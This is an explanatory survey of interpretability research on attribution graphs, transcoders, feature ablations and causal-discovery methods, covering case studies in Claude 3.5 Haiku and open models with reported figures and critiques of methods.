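In the graphs, the text stream supplied 90% of the influence on picture features in the first step but only 5% in the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" should therefore remove the cat only if it is done early. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of 36 pictures, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none. The people who judged the pictures didn't know which intervention had produced them.

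Another experiment compared ways of choosing which features to suppress. The model tends to draw stop signs, ladybirds and pomegranates in red even when the prompt asks for another colour. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three other features, and varied only how they chose those three. Each row of the table covers 240 pictures.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
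|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| Red feature only | 56% | 0% |
| Red, plus three most active on the prompt | 64% | 0.4% |
| Red, plus three most specific to the prompt | 23% | 76% |
| Red, plus three often active at the same time | 77% | 22% |
| Red, plus three from the graph | 82% | 14% |

The difference between 82% and 77% is not statistically significant, so the graph's main advantage was that it damaged fewer objects. A test that only counted colours would not detect this damage. The researchers multiplied the features by −80, a change 81 times as large as setting them to zero, so the experiment is better evidence that the graph is useful for controlling the model than that it measures what the features normally do.

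### When one feature isn't necessary

An ablation can also fail because the feature has substitutes. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied SAE features that respond to a single word, so it was clear which word's logit to measure. They removed each feature wherever it was active and recorded the change in that logit. As controls, they removed random features from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers.

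Most of these effects are too small to call the features "necessary". With the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2 2B, removing a feature lowered the word's logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last, which reduces the odds of the word by about 2% and 23%. Across all the models, only 13% of features for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of features for numbers. The test may also underrate early features, because it measured the model's tendency to write the word next, while an early feature may mainly pass information about the current input word to later layers. In the Gemma models, removing early features did disturb later layers much more than removing late ones.

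Cho and colleagues also checked how easily the word could still be read from the residual stream at the same layer after the ablation. They counted a word as recovered if its rank among all possible tokens stayed within twice its original value. The word was recovered for 62–71% of features in the Gemma-2 models. For LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, the figure was 96–98%, so other features, or the part of the residual stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct, must have carried nearly the same information.

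These SAEs were trained on different models, so differences between the models could explain the gap. But effects also differed between SAEs trained on the same Gemma models. For the same words, features from BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK, had larger effects on later layers than features from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU. When the researchers changed only the activation function, JumpReLU features had the larger effects, so the BatchTopK SAEs' larger effects relative to Gemma Scope probably came from other aspects of training.

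If zeroing one feature has no effect, the graph may still be right about the concept, because the model may have the same information elsewhere. Ablating the whole supernode is a fairer test. An ablation that works with one dictionary may not work with another, and Cho and colleagues recommend repeating the tests when switching to a different family of SAEs.

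## Maps found in language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku recalls facts, adds numbers, writes rhymes and decides whether it knows an answer. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Each case is evidence that a mechanism operates on certain prompts, but together they don't show how common such mechanisms are. The researchers say that even in the successful cases, their diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

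### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out the state first, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training text. The main paths in the graph go through the state:

```
"Dallas"  → Texas         ─┐
                           ├→ say "Austin" → "Austin"
"capital" → say a capital ─┘
```

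Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" stopped the model from completing the sentence with a capital.

They then tried to replace Texas with California. To find features for California, they traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than if the model had only stopped answering "Austin", because the later layers had to combine the new state with the request for a capital. Swaps that inserted a place other than a US state needed larger activations.

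The graph also contains direct positive arrows from "Dallas" features to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut together. The swap shows that the Texas route can determine the answer, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes on an ordinary run. It is also unclear why a late feature activates just before "Austin" and makes that word less likely. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features in the last layers and suspect they regulate the model's confidence.

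The Texas step also appears without transcoders. Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using only the model's own neurons. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups like those in Haiku. Changing a group's strength altered the top answer as expected for every group except "state". For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

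The agreement across different models and different kinds of node is good evidence for the intermediate step. It is weaker evidence for the six groups, because the researchers already knew the Haiku graph when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. The group labels are also imprecise. Of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas.

### Adding 36 and 59

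Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Instead of adding the units and carrying a 1, the model works out the last digit and the rough size of the answer in parallel:

```
ends in 6, ends in 9 → "6 and 9" lookup           → sum ends in 5 ─┐

├→ 95
near 36, near 60     → "near 36 + near 60" lookup → sum near 92   ─┘
```

A third path has intermediate precision. None of the paths needs a carry, because only one number near 92 ends in 5. This may be relevant to why supervised methods failed to find a clear carry variable in other models.

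The lookup features are necessary because a single step can't compute a general sum. Before its threshold, a transcoder feature that reads two numbers x and y adds up separate contributions from each:

$$h(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + c$$

It follows that

$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)$$

A feature that activates when the contributions from two numbers add up to more than a threshold cannot detect only sums of 5. It would have to activate on both 1+4 and 2+3. The pairs 1+3 and 2+4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them would also exceed the threshold, even though their sums are 4 and 6. A feature for one particular pair avoids this problem. If a first number ending in 6 contributes 1, a second number ending in 9 contributes 1, and the threshold is 1.5, the feature activates only when both are present. A later feature can then combine "6 and 9", "7 and 8" and the other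 pairs whose sums end in 5.

This argument also covers ordinary neurons, but not gated ones, which multiply two sums. If s is the sum, the product (s − 4)(6 − s) is positive for only one whole number, s = 5. A transcoder trained on a model with gated neurons would therefore have to build the sum from narrower features even if the model did not.

The interventions supported the graph's separation of the paths. Suppressing the features for either last digit weakened the whole last-digit path and left "sum near 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough sizes did the reverse. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which has the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6+6, but the model answered 91. Both answers kept the correct 9 in the tens place, as the graph predicts. The last digits are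 less informative because the researchers had set the features to the negative of their normal values, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits.

To see whether other sums work the same way, the researchers took the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums they had used to check their labels. The prompt-independent connections between these features showed a more general version of the same graph. Features for the separate numbers feed lookup features, which feed features for properties of the sum. For example, features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from the lookup features for both "6 and 9" and "7 and 8". Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

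The "6 and 9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token should be the year, 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 and 9" feature with one for "9 and 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. They don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it chooses the numbers to add.

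When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the shorter prompt, with no sign of the school method. Its explanation was therefore a poor description of the calculation, probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written text and learned to do arithmetic separately.

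### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". These features promote "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected improvisation, in which the model reaches the end of the line before choosing a word that rhymes and makes sense.

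To test the location, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green", at one token after another. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active nowhere else in the prompt, so suppressing them at other tokens was unlikely to do much. But injecting "green" at another token, such as the one just before the last word, could have changed the final word, and it didn't.

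The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, and suppressing them made the model write a transition that suits "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The resulting line often made sense, as in "And all the world is wet and green", though this no longer rhymed with "fall". One example presented as a success ends with "hare" instead of "rabbit", which suggests that the injected features represent the animal as well as the word.

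The 70% measures how well an artificial plan controls the line, not how often the model plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have lacked the necessary features.

Work on open models has found less planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to write a context that fits it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Among the Qwen-3 models they traced, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose "an" reliably, while the two smallest always chose "a".

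In the 14-billion-parameter model, "accountant" features activate features for the article "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely on prompts that models had answered correctly. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely on prompts that models had got wrong, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while multiplying random features did not help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers kept all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features must work partly through intermediate features. On rhyming couplets, however, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to reach it.

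*Where's the Plan* (2026) calls a position compatible with planning if a probe can predict the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions. It calls a position a causally active planning site only if replacing its activation with one from a different rhyme changes what the model writes. The Haiku experiments meet a standard close to the stricter one, since changing features at the line break changed the ending.

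*Planning or Improvisation* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for such a site in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Across seven combinations of model, cross-layer transcoder and rhyme, steering had its effect at the last token before the rhyme or, in one case, the token before that. The effect was large enough to matter for the generated text in only two combinations. Strong steering at the line break made the injected word the first word of the line, rather than the last, in 703 of 720 samples.

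Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from "rabbit", so Jacopin's inexact replication could have missed features that represent a plan. Another of Jacopin's tests, which didn't use features, replaced the entire residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with the stream from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These small models therefore seem to make little use of the line break for rhyming, even if the transcoders missed some features. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Haiku result applies rather than a refutation of it.

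*What's the plan* (2026) shows that features for words that rhyme with "night" behave differently in two models of similar size, so size isn't the only factor. In Gemma 2 9B, the feature is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, and steering there can change the rhyme. It is not active after the second line, where the model has no rhyme to prepare. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding feature is not active at the first line break, and steering there doesn't change the rhyme.

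### Known names and features that stay off

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it has no record of him. Without the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable guess for a system that predicts text, so something must prevent it when the model answers as the assistant.

In the graph for the apology, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the refusal. These features receive direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so they seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. This doesn't explain why the model answers when the user asks about Michael Jordan.

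An ordinary graph for the Jordan prompt can show why the model outputs "basketball" and not "football", but it can't fully show why the model answers at all. Suppose the chat format adds 3 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, an unfamiliar name adds 1, and a recognised name subtracts 5. The input is 4 for Batkin, so the feature is active. It is −2 for Jordan, so the feature is off, and the graph omits both the feature and the arrow showing what turned it off.

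Lindsey and colleagues found the missing arrows by comparing the two prompts. They took the "can't answer" features from the Batkin prompt and checked them on the Jordan prompt, where each was inactive or weaker. They then traced the inputs to these features and found that features for known entities and known answers suppressed them. This method works when a researcher can think of a similar prompt on which the suppressed feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search for features that would become active if just one other feature were removed, but a dictionary has tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

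The interventions mostly agreed with this account. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal, although the graph suggests it should make one more likely. Many of the effects required activations far above the normal level. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

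The same features help explain a natural hallucination. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and answered as if it could also recall one of his papers. This case doesn't show how often familiar names cause hallucinations.

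### Shared steps across languages and an unstated diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs share features for antonyms, size and "large", while separate features track the language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can therefore be active in several languages without being equally important in each.

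Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in the right language each time. The researchers had to insert the synonym features at six times their usual activation, although the answers began to change at about four times. The antonym features appear to influence the step from "small" to "large" by changing where attention heads attend. The graphs can't show this important interaction, so they are better at showing which concepts the languages share than how the model turns one concept into another.

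In a medical example, the model had to suggest which other symptom to ask about in a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and headache. It chose visual disturbances. The graph shows features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, even though the prompt never mentions the condition. Suppressing these features made the model suggest decreased appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that the model also represented as possible diagnoses.

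Another medical graph was less conclusive. The prompt described signs of heart failure, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. That is a sensible way to distinguish heart failure from a blocked blood supply to the heart, but the features for blocked blood supply received only weak input from the listed symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or simply associated heart problems with chest pain.

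### Graphs of open models

By August 2025, several groups had independently implemented attribution graphs, and users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000. A joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reviewed the results. The graphs generally made sense and reproduced many of the original findings. They also had gaps and parts that nobody could interpret, and error nodes often blocked the important paths. The mechanisms in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku.

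The post also gives a reason to interpret the addition graph cautiously. Earlier work by Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with operations like those of trigonometry, but graphs for the same task show lookup features. Transcoder training rewards accurate reconstruction but not preserving the geometry of the model's representations, so it can break a smooth structure into many separate cases. The lookup features could usefully describe what happens on each sum without being the simplest account of how the model adds.

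*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4B, which processes images as well as text, using new transcoders and human experts to extract the final circuits. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) traces the features involved when an AI agent writes to, reads from or manages its memory. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, the features for managing memory had a clear causal effect of 0.27, compared with 0.06 for writing and 0.05 for reading. In the 4-billion-parameter model, writing and reading rose to 0.29 and 0.33. The experiments used random features from the same layers as controls, and circuits had also become detectable in the same order in Qwen-3. As with planning, failing to find a circuit in a small model is little evidence that larger models lack it.

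A mechanism that researchers already understand offers a more demanding test. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons in GPT-2 small that help it predict that a war ended in a later year than it began. These neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on the same model and checked whether a graph would recover this mechanism.

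The result was a partial match. Unlike the original neurons, some features were unaffected by the starting year, and others responded to only a few starting years, in one case just 1711. One fairly influential feature worked against the task by promoting small numbers.

The graph also contained features that the earlier study had not reported. One promotes multiples of 5. Another promotes even numbers after odd starting years, and in ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a contrast, such as "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites, which would be hard to guess from the task. An even year isn't more correct than an odd one, so the feature's influence on the output doesn't make it part of the greater-than mechanism.

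Goodfire selected all these features using only the year 1711, whereas the 2023 study combined evidence from many years. Averaging over more prompts might remove some of the irrelevant features and make the two accounts agree more closely.

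## From one prompt to a graph that holds across prompts

A graph for one prompt doesn't show which of its features would matter on other prompts. In Goodfire's graph for a prompt about a war that began in 1711, for example, one feature responded to that year and no other. A general map would have to include every connection the model uses on any prompt. Researchers have tried to find these connections either by computing them from the model's weights or by recording feature activations on many prompts and inferring the connections statistically.

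### Virtual weights and interference

The virtual weights in an attribution graph include routes through attention heads, which vary with the prompt. For a general map, Ameisen and colleagues use only the part that goes directly through the residual stream:

$$V_{s \to t} = \left(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} d_s^{\ell}\right) \cdot e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that feature s writes at layer ℓ, and $e_t$ is the direction that feature t reads.

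Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model. Some made sense, such as those to another "say a game name" feature and to a feature for Ultimate frisbee. Many others were to features with no clear connection to games.

We should expect large weights between unrelated features because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.03. But if we compare one direction with a million others, the largest dot product will be around 0.15 by chance. Researchers call the resulting connections interference weights. In a sample of 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens, Ameisen and colleagues found that even many of the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together. They might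 have missed rare texts that use these connections, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem, because real weights and interference weights can overlap in size. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found this overlap in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, where they trained small networks to imitate a known set of connections through a narrow layer, in one case with 128 features in 16 dimensions. They say that avoiding interference was the main reason for studying attribution graphs of single prompts.

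### Correcting for co-activation

One way to reduce interference is to study only the features that matter in a narrow domain, as in the addition graph over 10,000 sums. Another is to give more weight to connections between features that are active together. Ameisen and colleagues do this with target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V_{s \to t}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{s \to t}$$

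The fraction is the average activation of the source s, with each token weighted by the activation of the target t. In this invented example, the target is a "say a game name" feature that is active on only two tokens, at 3 and then at 1:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Activation on the two tokens | Weighted average | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate frisbee | 0.3 | 2, 0 | (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 1.5 | 0.45 |
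| Unrelated | 0.9 | 0, 0.2 | (3 × 0 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.05 | 0.045 |

The unrelated feature's virtual weight is three times the other feature's, but its corrected weight is only a tenth as large. For the real "say a game name" feature, the correction kept the two sensible connections and removed many of the unrelated ones.

The correction handles inhibition badly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known names switch off the "can't answer" features, which is why the model answers questions about Michael Jordan. If this suppression is always complete, the two groups are never active together, so $\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]$ is zero and the map omits the connection.

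Co-activation can also influence TWERA too much. A virtual weight of 0.02 gets a TWERA of 0.6 if the weighted average is 30, enough to rank above the frisbee feature. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with high TWERA values. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the results depend on the dataset used to measure co-activation, so TWERA isn't a reliable way to read connections from the weights alone. TWERA also leaves out everything that attention heads carry between positions.

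### Interference in a one-layer transformer

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic measured interference in a model small enough for them to study individual connections (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP layer. They then wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, including those through attention heads. This produced 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 for each of the model's parameters.

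They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to one token's logit, it is

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p\,(1-p)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token. Suppose $w$ is 2 and the source has an activation of 1 on one token in a thousand. If $p$ is 0.5 in those places, the effectiveness is 0.0005. If $p$ is 0.0001, it is 2,500 times smaller. A large weight therefore counts for little if it promotes a token that the rest of the model has ruled out. For weights that lead to features, Turner and colleagues recalculate whether the feature would be active without the weight, so they also detect inhibition.

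A weight's helpfulness is how much removing it increases the model's loss, on average. A negative value means the model predicts text better without the weight.

One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second. These weights connect an input token directly to the output, without any learned features, so a poor transcoder can't be causing the interference.

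Large weights are sometimes helpful, as they were for a feature that responds to Chinese text. For another feature, which is active on line breaks in code, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text. These weights suggest that the feature tracks position, but attention contributes nearly the opposite amount, so the two mostly cancel out. The important direct weights were negative ones from other kinds of white space, which keep the feature off when attention alone might activate it.

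Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, which corresponds to a drop of about 1% in the probability of the correct token. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 and still left 50 million connections to explain a very small model. Keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, seriously damaged the predictions.

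Ranking the weights better probably wouldn't shrink the map much. Helpfulness takes a lot of computation, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights and found that 47.6% had a positive average. Most of these contribute very little, and about 2.4% of all weights would account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness. But that is still 8 million weights, and the estimate doesn't include the effect of removing many weights together. Turner and colleagues suspect that the map needs different units, such as languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens.

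Another approach is to train a model to have few connections from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) reports that this produces circuits that hold generally rather than for a single input. These circuits are often simple, and their nodes can be as small as single neurons. However, Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which such circuits could be unfaithful to the model's computation. The approach also requires training a model for the purpose, so it doesn't map an existing one.

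### Learning a graph from activations

The statistical approach uses methods from causal discovery, which tries to infer causes from observations without experiments. The input here is a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each feature. The output is usually a directed acyclic graph, in which no path of arrows returns to its starting point. Checking every possible graph is impractical, since even ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸.

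Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced this search with a problem that standard optimisation software can handle. Their method, NOTEARS, models each variable as a weighted sum of the others plus noise. With the data in a table $X$ of $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and the weights in a matrix $W$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert X - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \text{tr}\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) - d = 0$$

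The first term is the prediction error, and the second favours graphs with few arrows. The constraint rules out cycles. $W \circ W$ is the matrix of squared weights, and the diagonal of its $k$-th power adds up the strengths of all routes with $k$ arrows that return to their starting point. The exponential adds all the powers together, dividing the $k$-th by $k!$. If A influences B with weight 0.5 and B influences A with weight 0.4, the squares are 0.25 and 0.16, and the left side of the constraint is about 0.04. This value falls smoothly to zero as either weight approaches zero.

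Because of the division by $k!$, this expression barely registers long cycles. Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, use another one:

$$-\log\det\left(sI - W \circ W\right) + d \log s$$

The number $s$ must be larger than the absolute value of every eigenvalue of $W \circ W$. For a single cycle of ten arrows with small weights and $s = 1$, DAGMA's expression is roughly 360,000 times as large as NOTEARS's. In practice, it is also about ten times faster to compute.

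Neither formula makes the arrows causal. Both methods assume that the rows are independent samples from the same source and that the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others. The second assumption rules out hidden common causes, which are hard to avoid when a table contains only some of a model's features. The basic form of NOTEARS also assumes linear relationships, but a transformer's layers are nonlinear.

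Even when the assumptions hold, the direction of an arrow can depend on the units of measurement. Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, generated data from four variables with known causes. NOTEARS came close to the right graph on the original data but reversed an arrow when they rescaled every variable to the same variance. This happens because NOTEARS minimizes unexplained variance. If y is always twice x and x has a variance of 1, an arrow from x to y leaves a variance of 1 unexplained, while the reverse arrow leaves 4, so the result is x → y. Multiplying x by 10 reverses the arrow. Similarly, the direction of an arrow between two features could depend on which one's activation varies more.

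### Causal Concept Graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) apply structure learning to GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. They take 300 questions from each of the reasoning datasets ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. For each dataset, they average the residual stream at layer 12 over all positions in the prompt and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 256 features, exactly 13 of which are active on each question. They then learn a graph of the 64 most frequently active features. They describe the acyclicity penalty as DAGMA's, but the formula they give is from NOTEARS.

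The three graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows. A graph of 64 nodes without cycles can have at most 2,016, so they contain 11% to 13% of the possible arrows. As a share of all 64 × 64 entries in the weight matrix, this is 5.5% to 6.3%.

To evaluate the graphs, Meherab and colleagues introduce the Causal Fidelity Score. They set a selected feature to zero, calculate the average change in the features its arrows point to, and divide this by the same quantity for a randomly chosen feature. Each ratio can be at most 10, and the score is the average of 20 ratios:

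| Features selected by | Average score |
|---|---|
| Number of outgoing arrows in the learned graph | 5.65 |
| Variance of activation ("ROME-style tracing") | 3.38 |
| Size of activation (SAE ranking) | 2.48 |
| Random choice | 1.03 |

The score is calculated entirely inside the fitted linear model and doesn't test interventions on GPT-2. Setting a feature to zero in that model changes the prediction for another feature by the first feature's activation times the weight of the arrow. The score therefore shows that features with many arrows in the learned graph have larger effects within that graph than random features, which often have no arrows. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reached the limit of 10 for this reason, and suggest choosing the random features from those with at least one outgoing arrow. They also say that their tracing baseline only ranks features by variance,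 whereas the original ROME method runs the model on corrupted inputs and restores parts of its internal state. Scoring 5.65 against the baseline's 3.38 therefore doesn't show that their method outperforms causal tracing.

A more basic problem is that all 64 features come from the same layer. While GPT-2 processes a prompt, a change at layer 12 can affect later layers but nothing else at layer 12. Any statistical dependence between these features must therefore come from earlier layers, from the text, or from the SAE itself. For example, one feature can displace another because the SAE requires exactly 13 to be active. The graph may still usefully summarize which concepts occur together in reasoning questions, but its arrows can't be steps in the model's reasoning on those prompts.

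Using features from several layers would solve this problem but not the problem of common causes. In a set of biology questions, features for "sunlight" and "leaf" may often be active together because many questions are about photosynthesis. If the table has no column for photosynthesis, causal discovery may draw an arrow between the two. A virtual weight avoids this error because it depends on what one feature writes and what the other reads, not on how often the two are active together. It reflects the network's actual wiring to the extent that the transcoder reproduces it, but some of that wiring is interference.

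TWERA combines virtual weights with co-activation. It can't create a connection where the virtual weight is zero, but it can make a weak connection look important because the two concepts often appear in the same texts. To map the model's mechanism, it makes sense to start from the weights and use co-activation to decide which connections to test first.

### Concept graphs from rewritten texts

Correlations in the text are less of a problem if one can change the text. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, build a graph from the input through concepts to the model's classification. The nodes are concepts that the model names when prompted, rather than features of its internal activity. The procedure has four steps:

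1. The model classifies a set of texts, for example by deciding whether a patient has migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as sensitivity to light, and marks which classes each concept supports in each text.
3. It rewrites each text repeatedly, trying to change one concept at a time. The method accepts a new version only if the target concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed.
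4. A causal discovery algorithm called σ-CG, which allows cycles, learns a graph from the resulting texts.

Suppose nearly every patient with a strong headache in the original data also complains of sensitivity to light. Rewriting can produce a case with the headache alone, which helps separate the two symptoms' effects on the diagnosis.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested the method on Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS 20B, using three tasks: diagnosing, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and choosing the better of two answers to a question. For the last task, they made a separate graph for each question because the reasons for preferring one answer varied too much between topics. One graph may therefore not cover a whole task, even when it is made of named concepts.

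They had no correct graph to compare against, so they checked whether the concepts with arrows into the model's decision predicted it well. In diagnosis, these concepts predicted Gemini's answers with 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 61% for sets of concepts that left out at least one of them. Across all models and tasks, the advantage was between 2 and 8 percentage points. This is a modest improvement, and the average used for comparison includes poor sets of concepts. Good prediction also doesn't establish the direction of an arrow. The test covers only direct connections to the decision, so longer chains in the graph remain unverified.

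The same model proposes the concepts, marks them, rewrites the texts and makes the final decision. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues recognise that its errors could spread from one step to the next, and suggest checks by people or other models. The concepts a model names may also not be the ones it uses internally. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 included carrying the 1, but the attribution graph contained no carry. A graph based on the model's own explanation could well include one.

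## Whether the graph shows the model's own mechanism

Different sorting algorithms put the same list in the same order, so the result alone doesn't show which algorithm a program used. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) raises the same problem for transcoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) only describes what an activation contains, so a poor one may be hard to use but won't misrepresent the computation. A transcoder replaces a step of the computation, so it can have readable features and small errors on ordinary text but still compute its output differently from the model.

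### Skipped steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem on a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first MLP layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

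Its second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum in the last formula is 0 and so is i.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second. Four of its features each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and they write to the outputs of both layers. The CLT had become a lookup table, and its graph leads straight from the inputs to the answer. Per-layer transcoders were just as accurate, but their second-layer features take e, f, g and h as input, as the model's own neuron does.

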